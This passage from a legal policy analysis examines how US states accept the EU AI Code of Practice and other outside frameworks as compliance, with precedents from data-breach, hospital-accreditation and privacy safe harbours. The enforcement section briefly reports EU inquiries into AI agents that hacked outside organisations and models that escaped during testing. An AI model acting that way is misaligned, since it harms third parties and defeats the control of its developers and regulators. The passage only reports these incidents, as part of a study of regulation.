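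The example also weakens part of OpenAI's 2025 case for accepting the Code. Lehane warned of duplication and conflict, but if one document can explain how a company meets both sets of rules, the remaining duplication is probably modest. Most of it would be in the separate reports, and a state can reduce this by accepting a copy of the European report where it contains the same information.

### Enforcement since August 2026

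The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. It can now demand documents, evaluate models itself, require corrections and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

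The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set asked developers, whom the Commission did not name, about the security of their models, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content or joined informal talks with the Office.

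These requests come before any formal case. Each must include a deadline and a warning of possible fines for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can then evaluate the model itself.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report, said that the AI Office had already seen documents both companies disclosed voluntarily and had found them insufficient. Both companies had signed the whole Code, but this did not prevent the inquiry. Under OpenAI's 2025 proposal, the same signatures would have established compliance in California.

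The main legal dispute is whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, argue that the current rules do not apply to research, testing or development. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier says the Commission can act from the testing phase onwards if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market (The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*). *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) also cites legal experts who question how far the Commission's powers extend.

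The Code's text supports the Commission, since signatories promise to assess risks during development as well as after release. But the Code cannot extend the Act's scope. If a court held that the Act did not cover testing, a signatory could break its promises about testing without risking a fine. A state that had accepted the signature as compliance could not then rely on European enforcement for the kind of incident that led OpenAI to ask California for stricter rules.

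The Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, perhaps in December or January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The sources thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the Act's exemptions for research. The Commission itself confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

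It is too early to call this enforcement weak, since four months is a short time for a regulator to investigate such incidents and reach a decision. But the AI Office faces practical limits. It has about 125 staff, while the Code's drafters wanted 200 people working on the AI Act, half of them in its safety unit. It also took months to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos model for testing after the US government issued export control orders, and an EU official conceded that this could happen again. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, which gives the Commission a political reason to be cautious.

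### If the Commission does not act

Suppose a developer signs the Code, releases a model without the promised outside evaluation, and the Commission decides not to pursue the matter. A state that had accepted the Code as compliance would first have to learn that the evaluation was skipped. It could read any public summaries and any findings that outside evaluators chose to publish. But the Model Report goes to the AI Office, which must keep confidential information secret, and nothing in the Code entitles an American state to a copy. Regnier said in October that the rules had already forced companies to hand over information, but he declined to give details.

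The state would have no obvious way to make the Commission reconsider. The AI Office's general complaints tool does not cover the duties in Articles 53 to 55. A separate channel covers them, but only for companies that build their own systems on another provider's model. State officials could write to the Commission, but it would be free to do nothing, and they would probably lack standing to challenge its inaction in an EU court.

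The state's own power to enforce would depend on how its clause was worded. If the clause protected every signatory, the attorney general could prove that the developer had skipped the evaluation and still lose the case. If it protected developers only to the extent that they adhered to the Code, as the enacted laws do for designated federal standards, the attorney general could sue without waiting for the Commission. Leaving aside the constitutional questions about adopting foreign rules, a state court would then have to interpret the Code itself. It could decide fairly easily whether a company had reported a death within 10 days, but without the AI Office's help it would find it much harder to decide whether the company's safeguards were "appropriate" or its tests "state of the art".

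The state could make its task easier by requiring developers to send it the same frameworks, Model Reports and incident reports that they send to the AI Office, as New York does for incident reports under a designated federal standard. The EU's confidentiality rules mainly restrict what the authorities may disclose, so a developer could usually share its own documents, although it might need permission to include an outside evaluator's report. The state would have its own evidence, but it would need secure storage and staff who could understand long technical reports. OpenAI's proposal was meant to avoid much of that work.

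## How similar clauses have worked in other laws

Laws in other fields have long relied on outside standards or inspections. The reward for following an outside framework varies widely among recent state laws on data security and AI. The AI provisions have little record, since Texas's took effect in January 2026 and Colorado's never did. Three older schemes, in hospital care and data privacy, have run long enough for auditors, researchers and regulators to find out what went wrong.

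### Ohio's defence after a data breach

Since November 2018, Ohio has given companies an affirmative defence when customers sue in tort, claiming that poor security caused a data breach. To qualify under *Section 1354.02* of the Ohio Revised Code, a company must "create, maintain, and comply with" a written cybersecurity programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. LexisNexis' *Ohio Law Provides Legal Safe Harbor for Compliant Cybersecurity Programs* explains that a company can defeat the claim by proving that it met these conditions before the breach.

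The legislature chose the outside standards itself. According to *Promoting Better Cybersecurity*, an analysis from Cleveland State University's law school, the law lists six general industry frameworks and four federal laws or regulations. A business can qualify by conforming to one of those federal laws only if that law already regulates it. The law also accepts the payment card industry's security standard, but only if the company conforms to one of the six general frameworks too.

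The Ohio Revised Code's *Section 1354.03* requires conformity to the "current version" of a framework, so the requirement changes when the framework does, but companies get time to adjust. For example, if a company relies on several frameworks and two or more are revised, it has one year from the latest publication date to conform to them all, according to FindLaw's *Ohio Revised Code Title XIII. Commercial Transactions § 1354.03* (2024). This prevents a company from losing its defence as soon as a framework is revised, but no Ohio official has to decide whether the new version is still good enough.

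Proving conformity may be difficult. Vorys' *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation* notes that many of the frameworks, including NIST's, have no standard certification process. A court would have to examine the company's programme after the breach, probably with the help of competing experts. That makes the defence uncertain, but it also prevents a company from obtaining it just by announcing that it follows NIST.

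### Texas's defence for companies that find their own violations

Texas's AI law prohibits a few practices, such as intentionally developing AI to encourage suicide or to discriminate unlawfully. Following NIST's framework does not by itself protect a company, although lawyers often describe the law as having a NIST safe harbour.

Under section 552.105(e) of the Texas Legislature's *Chapter 552. Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a defendant may not be found liable if it discovers a violation in one of four ways:

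- feedback from a developer, a deployer or someone else who believes a violation has occurred;
- testing, including deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave;
- following guidelines set by state agencies;
- an internal review process, if the defendant substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework.

The NIST condition applies only to internal review, so a company that finds a violation by testing its system can use the defence without following any framework. A company that learns of the violation from the attorney general would need a different defence, even if it followed NIST fully.

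The clause also doesn't say that the company must fix the violation it discovers. A separate section gives every company 60 days to cure a violation after the attorney general sends notice, and the attorney general cannot sue a company that does so and documents the cure. But a company that discovered its own violation and did nothing could argue that section 552.105(e) still protected it. A court might resist that reading, particularly because most of the prohibitions require intent, and it is hard to see how a company could "discover" its own intent. The drafters could have avoided the argument by adding the words "and cures".

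Texas accepts the "most recent version" of NIST's profile, so it also uses a changing reference. It alternatively accepts any "nationally or internationally recognized risk management framework", which is a much looser standard. A developer could argue that the EU Code of Practice is such a framework, and no Texas agency would have compared the Code with Texas law beforehand.

The defence applies to actions by the attorney general, who can seek $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation that cannot be cured. Private parties cannot sue under the chapter.

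Texas law deems a federally insured financial institution compliant with the state's ban on AI discrimination if it complies with "all federal and state banking laws and regulations". Read literally, this condition is so broad that a bank could lose the protection because of a late filing unrelated to AI or discrimination.

### Colorado's repealed defence

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required more of companies than Texas's law did. They had to take reasonable care to prevent AI systems from discriminating in important decisions, such as those about jobs and loans. Companies that used such systems could show reasonable care by maintaining a risk management programme consistent with NIST's framework, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

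The 2024 Act, Senate Bill 24-205, also contained an affirmative defence, similar to the Texas one but stricter. To use it, a company had to discover a violation through feedback, testing or internal review, cure it, and otherwise comply with NIST's framework or an accepted alternative. Another recognised framework qualified only if it was at least substantially equivalent to the Act's own requirements. Texas kept the methods of discovery, dropped the cure requirement from the defence, and applied the NIST condition to only one of the methods.

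Colorado's 2024 AI Act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) confirms that the 2024 Act will not take effect. The replacement starts on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

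The new law has no NIST defence. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* reports that the legislature removed the affirmative defences along with the duty of care and the obligation to run a risk management programme. Companies have little need of the defences now that those duties are gone. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) mainly requires companies to tell people when AI materially influences an important decision about them, and to offer correction and human review after a bad outcome.

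The new law does contain several clauses that accept compliance with other laws, and they vary greatly in quality.

Colorado's clause on credit notices is the most careful. Federal law already requires a lender to send a notice when it turns someone down. Colorado accepts that notice in place of its own if it "also satisfies" Colorado's requirements. The lender can add a brief statement that it used AI, with instructions for obtaining more information, and send one document instead of two, and the consumer still gets all the information Colorado requires.

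Schools and universities can use their existing procedures under the federal law on student records. They must still offer a reasonable way to request correction of inaccurate data and reconsideration of a decision.

Colorado's new AI law gives insurers a much broader safe harbour. An insurer complies with the law in its insurance business if it is "subject to" the state's separate statute on algorithms in insurance. The clause doesn't require the insurer to obey that statute. If the insurer breaks it, the insurance regulator can act under insurance law, but the insurer still has a good argument that it has not violated the AI law. This may be a sensible way to divide work between two regulators in the same state. It would be riskier with a federal or EU regulator, which Colorado could not order to act.

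### What remains of legal protection in California's Senate Bill 813

California's Senate Bill 813 originally proposed very strong protection, but the version Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 provides almost none.

The March 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private certifiers. If an AI model was certified when it caused an injury, its developer would have had an affirmative defence to claims for personal injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) called this an immunity shield and argued that immunity reduces the incentive to take care and makes injured people bear losses they did not cause.

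The committee also doubted that the certifiers would be properly supervised. They would have audited their own independence and reported the results to the attorney general, who would have had no power to modify their plans for certifying developers. The bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, said that probably only a handful of bodies had the expertise to qualify and that it was one of them. Both the California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California opposed the bill.

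The attorney general could have revoked a certifier's designation if a model it had certified caused significant harm. But the defence depended on certification at the time of the injury, so revoking the designation afterwards would not have removed the defence against claims over the injuries that prompted it.

By May 2025, SB 813 offered certified developers only a rebuttable presumption that they had exercised reasonable care, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that a later version removed the presumption. The legislature then considered a state commission that would write AI safety standards, but also dropped that in the final amendments.

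The final text of California's SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to develop criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating expert auditors, known as independent verification organisations. The state does not certify developers or models, and developers do not have to hire an auditor. The auditors may take payment from the companies they assess, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

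Only section 8898.4(b) deals with lawsuits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The audit counts only as evidence, the weakest of the legal effects, so the developer gets no presumption or defence.

Even this evidence may be weak. The law defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, but a company could have excellent controls and still release a dangerous model. Section 8898.4(b) also doesn't require the company to have passed the audit. The final text leaves unclear which standards will count, because it mostly directs the agency to set criteria for auditors, not tests for AI models.

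The agency must also, where practicable, let companies avoid duplicate work by reusing audits prepared for substantially similar requirements, but only if those audits satisfy the California law's requirements. Colorado likewise accepts credit notices without lowering its standard.

| Law | Trigger | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio's data-breach law | A written security programme that reasonably conforms to a listed framework, and compliance with that programme | Affirmative defence to certain tort claims |
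| Texas's AI law | Discovering a violation in one of four ways, one of which requires substantial compliance with NIST's profile or another recognised framework | No liability in an action by the attorney general |
| Colorado's 2024 Act (never in force) | Discovering and curing a violation, and otherwise complying with NIST's framework or an accepted alternative | Affirmative defence |
| Colorado's 2026 law (from January 2027) | For lenders, a federal notice that also meets Colorado's requirements; for insurers, being subject to the state's insurance statute | Deemed compliance with the notice duties or, for insurance business, with the whole law |
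| California's Senate Bill 813 | An audit in accordance with a standard identified under the law | Relevant evidence only |

### Private accreditation of hospitals in Medicare

Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, pays hospitals only if they meet federal health and safety conditions. Since 1965, a hospital has been able to meet most of these conditions by getting accreditation from an approved private body instead of passing a government inspection. The law then treats the hospital as complying with those conditions, which hospitals call "deemed status".

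The accreditor inspects the hospital against the accreditor's own standards. State agencies then reinspect a sample of accredited hospitals for the federal government, normally within 60 days. These validation surveys make it possible to measure how much the accreditors miss.

The Joint Commission, the largest hospital accreditor, missed serious deficiencies at many hospitals in the early 2000s. *CMS Needs Additional Authority to Adequately Oversee Patient Safety in Hospitals* (2004), a report by Congress's auditor, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined validation surveys of 500 hospitals that the Joint Commission had accredited. State inspectors had found serious deficiencies in 157 of them. The Joint Commission had found none in 123 of those 157, or 78 per cent.

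Most of the problems are unlikely to have arisen in the few weeks between the two inspections, though a hospital's deterioration in that time may explain some of the difference.

The government's measure made the accreditor look better. It divided the number of hospitals with missed problems by the number of all hospitals that state agencies had re-inspected, including those with no problems. For the GAO's sample, that gives 123 out of 500, or about 25 per cent. A regulator that wants to know whether an accreditor can detect dangerous problems needs the 78 per cent figure.

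The agency that runs Medicare could do little about the problem because Congress had named the Joint Commission in the statute. The agency could withdraw its approval of other accreditors, but not of the Joint Commission. Congress ended this special status in 2008. Since July 2010, the Joint Commission has had to apply for approval like its competitors and show that its standards meet or exceed the federal conditions.

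Missed deficiencies do not necessarily mean more patients die. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa, Feyman and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that relied on state inspections, using data on about 4.2 million Medicare patients. For 15 common medical conditions, 10.2 per cent of patients at accredited hospitals died within 30 days, compared with 10.6 per cent at the others, a difference that did not meet the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. Death rates after surgery were 2.4 per cent in both groups.

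Hospital accreditation seems to protect patients about as well as direct government inspection does. This evidence comes from an observational study, however, and accredited hospitals differ from the others in size and location, which could have affected the results. The study also does not show that either kind of inspection works well.

Medicare's trigger is reasonably strong, since a hospital must undergo an inspection. The rule for losing protection also works for individual hospitals. If a validation survey finds a serious deficiency, the hospital loses its deemed status and the state agency supervises it until it fixes the problem. The way equivalence was judged was the weak part before 2010, because Congress had permanently judged one accreditor to be equivalent and the agency could not reverse that decision.

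Accreditors also depend on fees from the hospitals they inspect, and some have affiliates that sell consulting to the same hospitals. In February 2024, the agency proposed rules to limit these conflicts of interest. Ordinary validation surveys let the government see the effects of these conflicts, but would not remove the conflicts themselves.

### Self-certification under the EU-US Safe Harbour

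European data protection law generally prohibited companies from sending personal data to countries that did not protect it adequately, and the United States had no general privacy law. In July 2000, the European Commission allowed American companies to receive European data if they joined a scheme called Safe Harbour and promised to follow its seven privacy principles, including notice, security and access.

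A company joined by certifying itself to the US Department of Commerce each year and did not need an outside audit. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could treat broken promises as a deceptive practice.

The consultant Chris Connolly tested the scheme in *The US Safe Harbor: Fact or Fiction?* (2008). The Department of Commerce listed 1,597 organisations, but only 1,109 were current members once he removed duplicates, defunct companies and lapsed certifications. Only 348 of those met the most basic requirements, such as offering an independent and affordable way to resolve complaints. Another 206 organisations falsely claimed on their websites to be members.

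When Connolly's firm repeated the check in 2013, it found 427 false claims. Membership had grown to 3,246 by then, so the number of false claims per 100 members had fallen from about 19 to 13. The lower rate was still a concern because the scheme relied on companies to make truthful statements when they joined. Both reviews mainly covered what companies published, so they could not show whether members handled people's data better or worse than their privacy policies suggested.

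The FTC brought its first Safe Harbour case in 2009, nine years after the scheme began. It had brought ten by November 2013, when the European Commission published a critical review. In January 2014, the FTC settled with 12 more companies over false claims.

Some companies paid private seal programmes to check their privacy practices, but these programmes were not always reliable. In 2014, the FTC alleged that TRUSTe, one of the best known, had failed to carry out more than 1,000 promised yearly reviews of its clients between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle the case.

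The Court of Justice of the European Union invalidated Safe Harbour on 6 October 2015, in a case brought by the Austrian privacy campaigner Maximillian Schrems. It did so mainly because the Commission had failed to establish that American law protected Europeans' data at a level essentially equivalent to the EU's, not because of false claims. American national security requirements overrode the Safe Harbour principles whenever the two conflicted, and Europeans had no effective legal remedy against surveillance.

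The court did not reject self-certification itself, but said its reliability depends on effective ways to detect and punish violations. It also held that the Commission must periodically check whether its finding of adequate protection is still justified, and that national privacy regulators must remain free to examine complaints.

The most obvious failure was the trigger, because a company could receive European data without anyone having to verify its statement first. The Commission, which judged equivalence, also failed. It assessed the arrangement in 2000, did not publish a list of serious defects until 2013, and still had not withdrawn its decision when the court struck it down two years later.

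Protection also ended badly for companies. More than 4,000 members lost their legal basis for transfers on the day of the judgment, including those that had kept all their commitments. The law provided no transition period, though national regulators gave companies until the end of January 2016 to find an alternative before considering coordinated enforcement.

### Industry programmes for children's privacy

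The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 requires many websites and apps to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. An industry body can write its own guidelines and ask the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to approve them. A company that follows approved guidelines counts as complying with the FTC's rule under the Act.

The safe harbour in the US children's online privacy rule (COPPA) is closer to the frontier AI laws than the other two schemes are. Its guidelines must offer "substantially the same or greater" protection compared with the rule, and a company that breaks them is no longer treated as complying with the rule. The FTC must also invite public comment and decide on each application within 180 days. California's frontier AI law has no deadline of this kind.

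The approved programmes must assess their members and discipline those that do not comply. Since 2013, they have had to review each member at least once a year and send the FTC an annual report.

The FTC approved the first programme in 2001 and did not remove one until August 2021. It had warned Aristotle International, a programme approved in 2012, that it might not be monitoring its members adequately. Aristotle withdrew, and the FTC took it off the list, so companies could no longer rely on Aristotle's approval to count as compliant.

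In 2017, TRUSTe, which ran an FTC-approved programme for children's websites, paid $100,000 to settle with New York's attorney general, who had found that it failed to check properly for illegal tracking on those sites. TRUSTe had settled with the FTC over missed reviews three years earlier, and the FTC had let it keep its approval.

In 2020 the FTC also brought a case against the games company Miniclip, which had continued to claim membership of a children's programme for about four years after the programme ended its participation in 2015. Parents could not easily have discovered the false claim, because programmes did not have to publish their membership lists. The FTC's 2025 revision of the rule requires programmes to publish these lists and to report more about how they supervise members.

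*"Won't Somebody Think of the Children?"* (2018), by Reyes, Wijesekera, Reardon and colleagues, tested 5,855 popular free Android apps for children and recorded what data they sent and to whom. It concluded that most of the apps potentially violated the law, including some that approved programmes had certified. The findings are tentative because an automated test can record that an app transmits an identifier but cannot always establish whether a legal exception applies. Still, the programmes could have run similar tests on their members' apps.

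The children's programme was better designed than it was run, and it shows that rules for withdrawing protection have little effect if nobody looks for violations. The outside standards had to match the federal rule, a public agency compared them directly, and companies were protected only if they actually complied. But the programmes earned fees from the companies they were supposed to discipline, and the regulator took 20 years to remove one.

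### How far the comparison carries to frontier AI

The three schemes covered thousands of organisations, and outsiders could count the failures. State inspectors could check whether a hospital met a written condition, and researchers could compare death rates, count expired certificates or record the data an app transmitted.

Few companies develop frontier AI, and there is no comparable measure of safety. Mass-casualty events are rare, so a year without one is almost no evidence that a company's safeguards are good. Experts also disagree about which tests would show that a model is safe. In a letter quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), several business groups described the AI auditing profession as "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked settled procedures and rules of conduct. The software trade group BSA argued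 in August 2026 that it was premature for California to create its own system for designating auditors.

These groups have an interest in avoiding audits, but their description is largely fair. A state inspector and a private accreditor who disagree about an operating theatre can refer to the same written condition, but two evaluators who disagree about whether a model could escape its developer's control may have used different tests, and nobody can be certain which was better. A second evaluation would still be useful, but its result would not be as clear as the GAO's 78 per cent.

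The small number of AI companies also makes conflicts of interest worse. A hospital accreditor has thousands of clients and can lose one, but an AI auditor with five possible clients may go out of business if it offends two of them.

But some of the old failures are much easier to avoid when a law covers few companies. The Department of Commerce had to keep track of more than 3,000 Safe Harbour members, whereas a state could quickly check every frontier developer's declaration. It could also compare every federal incident report with its own rules, if it received copies.

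The comparison with hospitals and children's websites is strongest for state duties that do not depend on disputed science, such as publishing a framework or reporting an incident on time. If outside supervisors often missed failures of this kind in those settings, a state has little reason to assume they will catch similar failures at AI companies.

The older schemes are a weaker guide to how well evaluators would judge whether a model is dangerous. They show that private reviewers can miss problems even when the standards are clear, and unclear standards are unlikely to make reviewers more reliable. But they cannot show how often a federal or European evaluator would miss a dangerous model, or whether a state agency would do better.

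## Legal limits on the clauses and their relation to federal pre-emption

Courts can strike down even a well-drafted clause, because state constitutions limit how far a legislature may delegate its power and the US Constitution makes federal law prevail over state law. No court appears to have ruled on the frontier AI clauses, so the best guidance comes from cases about firefighters' pay, medical devices and Holocaust-era insurance.

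### Whether a state can adopt rules that others will write later

Under the nondelegation doctrine, a legislature may not give away its lawmaking power. A clause that accepts a fixed version of an outside text raises little difficulty, because legislators can read that version before they vote. A clause that also accepts later amendments is more open to challenge, because it lets people whom the state's voters cannot remove change what counts as compliance after the vote.

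The leading California case is *Kugler v. Yocum*, which the state's Supreme Court decided in 1968. Residents of Alhambra, a small city next to Los Angeles, proposed an ordinance requiring the city to pay its firefighters at least the average of what the City and the County of Los Angeles paid theirs, recalculated every year. The council refused to hold a vote, arguing that the ordinance would let officials in Los Angeles set Alhambra's wages.

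The court ruled for the residents by five votes to two. It held that lawmakers must resolve the "truly fundamental issues" themselves and must provide safeguards against abuse. Alhambra would have settled the fundamental issue by choosing parity with Los Angeles, and the yearly calculation would only apply that policy. Los Angeles had its own reasons not to overpay firefighters, which served as the safeguard. The court added that lawmakers must choose an outside body they can expect to do its job reasonably. Alhambra's council also remained free to pay more than the minimum.

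Justice Burke dissented. He objected that the two Los Angeles authorities were "entirely without responsibility" to Alhambra's voters and taxpayers, and that a small city might not have the money to match them.

The Supreme Court of California, which also decided *Kugler*, reached the opposite result in *Bagley v. City of Manhattan Beach* (1976), a case about a proposal to let arbitrators settle firefighters' pay. It called reliance on *Kugler* "misplaced" because state statutes showed that the legislature wanted the city council itself to set salaries. *Bagley* therefore limits how a body can use power that the legislature has specifically given to it. California's Office of Emergency Services, for example, has to decide for itself whether a federal text meets the statutory test, and could not adopt a regulation that accepted whatever a federal agency declared to be equivalent.

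Courts elsewhere have been stricter. *Kugler* cites decisions from Arizona and New Mexico that reached the opposite result on laws tying pay for public works to prevailing local wages. It also cites a New Jersey decision that struck down a grant of power to the state's medical society, a private body, partly because the law did not protect against self-interested decisions. Courts in New York and Illinois would apply their own states' constitutions and need not follow California.

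### Federal guidance, private agreements and the EU Code

A federal guidance document would probably pass the test in *Kugler* if a state designated it under one of the enacted laws, because the legislature has already decided the main policy by setting reporting standards for the federal text to match. The law firm AALRR, discussing a later union case over a local ballot measure, identified the Alhambra council's power over salaries as a safeguard that the measure lacked. A state agency's power to refuse a federal text is a similar safeguard, as is its duty to withdraw or update its acceptance if the text weakens.

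Some risk remains because revocation can lag behind a federal amendment. The agency could avoid this risk by designating a specific dated version and reviewing each new version before accepting it. Developers would then need a short transition period between versions.

A clause that accepts a company's agreement with a federal agency is harder to defend, because the company has an interest in negotiating easy terms, whereas Los Angeles had an interest in keeping wages down. *Kugler* also quotes a Wisconsin case, *State v. Wakeen* (1953), in which the court let a statute define prohibited drugs by reference to private pharmaceutical publications because the publishers wrote them "independently of the statute and not in response to it". A developer, however, could negotiate a federal agreement because a state law rewarded it for having one.

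Two other California cases support the same conclusion. In a dispute over public employees' pay in San Francisco, the Supreme Court of California struck down part of a school board resolution that gave employee associations a veto over later changes in policy. In *Whitmire v. City of Eureka*, an appeal court read an ordinance's special amendment procedure as optional, because an exclusive procedure would have unlawfully delegated power to private individuals. A state that accepted private agreements should likewise keep the power to change what it accepts.

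Supporters of such a clause can reasonably answer that a legislature may make a law depend on a fact, and that the existence of an agreement is a fact. Illinois Senate Bill 3444 fits this argument fairly well because the bill lists three features that the agreement must have. OpenAI's 2025 letter fits it badly because the company and the agency could have put almost anything in a "safety-oriented agreement". But the argument only shows that a clause is constitutional, and a legislature can validly choose a fact that has little to do with safety.

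The EU Code falls between guidance and a private agreement. Its drafters wrote it for European law, so it is independent of any American statute, as *Wakeen* requires. The EU also wants developers to take safety seriously, which gives a state some reason to expect reasonable revisions. Yet Burke's objection is stronger here than in Alhambra, because Californians have no vote in the EU and the Commission may revise the Code for reasons unrelated to them.

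A legislature could reduce the risk by accepting only the July 2025 text or by requiring a state agency to approve each revision, but Senate Bill 3444 does neither.

### Why yielding to federal rules may protect state law

Congress can displace state law expressly, by saying so in a statute. Courts may also infer displacement (implied pre-emption) if Congress has taken over a whole field, if a company cannot obey both federal and state rules, or if the state rule obstructs the purpose of the federal one.

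Morrison Foerster argues that the state clauses weaken the case for implied pre-emption and may act as a "safety valve". If Congress required developers to report incidents to one federal agency and did not mention state law, a developer might argue that separate reports to three states obstruct a uniform national system. If California had designated the federal rule, it could answer that the developer may file only the federal report. A court would then have little reason to find that California's law obstructs the federal system or that the developer could not obey both laws.

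The argument is sound, but it protects only part of each law. A clause does not help a state until the state designates a federal text. In California and New York, the clause covers only incident reporting, so it would not help the states defend their duties on frameworks or transparency reports. It also gives no protection if Congress pre-empts the whole field, because a state duty is then invalid even if it is identical to the federal one.

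An express federal pre-emption clause would override the state clauses too, and Morrison Foerster limits its argument to a federal law without one. The firm suggests that the state clauses may influence whether Congress thinks it needs one. A state that refused to designate a plainly equivalent federal rule would weaken its case against pre-emption in Congress and in court, because the state would have caused the duplication.

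### State enforcement when federal officials do nothing

The clauses also create a pre-emption problem, because a state attorney general could sue over a breach of a designated federal standard even if the federal agency had reviewed the breach and decided not to act. Two US Supreme Court cases about medical devices show how a court might respond.

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), Lora Lohr sued the maker of her pacemaker after it failed and she needed emergency surgery. Federal law barred states from setting medical-device requirements that differed from or added to the federal ones. The Court held that Florida could still award damages for breaches of its own legal duties where those duties paralleled the federal requirements, because a damages remedy was not itself an additional requirement.

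In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), patients sued a consulting company that had helped a manufacturer obtain federal clearance for bone screws. They claimed the company had lied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about how surgeons would use the screws. The Court held that federal law displaced the claim because a company's dealings with a federal regulator are a federal matter, the FDA could punish fraud itself, and state lawsuits could upset its decisions about when to do so. The Court distinguished *Lohr* because the claims in that case rested on traditional state law, while the claim in *Buckman* existed only because of the federal approval process.

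A state attorney general's case is safest from pre-emption when it rests on a state-law duty, as it would if a developer reported an incident to nobody. The case would then resemble *Lohr*, because the state could prove a violation without asking the court to punish a breach of federal law.

A false statement in a report to a federal agency would be the riskiest case for the state, because it resembles the fraud claim in *Buckman*. A breach of an extra federal duty, such as a duty to preserve computer logs, is also risky because the state has no parallel duty. A late federal report falls between these cases, because California also wanted prompt notice of the incident but the federal rule would set the exact deadline.

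The state would have two answers to *Buckman*. First, the developer chose the federal standard when it could have continued under the state's own rules, and its declaration to the state is a state matter. Second, if the standard is only guidance, federal officials have no penalties of their own for the state to interfere with. The developer could reply that the agency deliberately kept the guidance voluntary and that state penalties defeat that choice. The developer's request to be held to the guidance weakens this reply, but courts have not decided the point for a clause of this kind.

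An attorney general should therefore plead a breach of the state duty wherever possible, and cite the federal breach as the reason the developer cannot claim deemed compliance. Congress could remove most of the uncertainty by expressly allowing states to enforce the federal standard.

### The EU Code and foreign affairs

A state that accepts the EU Code also has to consider the federal government's control of foreign policy. The main authority is *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003). California had required insurers operating in the state to disclose policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, many of them to people whom the Nazis later persecuted. An insurer that refused could lose its licence. The President had made agreements with Germany and other countries to settle claims on such policies through voluntary negotiation and an international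 commission.

The Supreme Court struck down California's law by five votes to four. The state was using compulsion on an issue the President had chosen to handle through cooperation, and the conflict was clear enough for federal policy to prevail.

A clause that lets developers use the EU Code is easier to defend. Developers could still choose to meet California's own duties, so the state would not be ordering anyone to follow European law. Nor would it be negotiating with the EU or threatening a foreign company over its conduct abroad. The President's criticism of European technology rules is also not a formal agreement like those in *Garamendi*. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Court said its earlier decisions on claims settlement rested on a narrow set of circumstances, which makes it harder to extend *Garamendi* to every disagreement over foreign policy.

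However, a court might treat the clause as compulsory if the state made its own route so burdensome that every developer had to sign the Code. The legal risk would also grow if the United States and the EU agreed on how European AI rules apply to American companies, because a state clause that penalised breaches of the Code could then conflict with that agreement.

### Executive Order 14365 and the lawsuits

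President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on 11 December 2025. It objects to a "patchwork" of state AI laws and instructs federal officials to oppose those the administration considers excessive. It does not itself displace any state law. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts it with the federal laws on airlines and vehicle emissions, in which Congress expressly took power away from the states. Congress has passed no such statute for AI, so the order depends on persuading courts or Congress.

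The order told the Justice Department to create an AI Litigation Task Force, which the department announced on 9 January 2026. Attorney General Pam Bondi's memo gave the task force "sole responsibility" for challenging state AI laws inconsistent with the administration's policy, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). The Commerce Department identifies burdensome laws and refers them to the task force. CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* lists the expected grounds for a challenge: that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations override it, or that it is otherwise illegal.

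The order also directed the Commerce Department to withhold some of the funding in a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states with AI laws that it considered onerous, according to Broadband Breakfast. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected, and Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue. In Congress, Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill to stop federal agencies from spending money to carry out the order.

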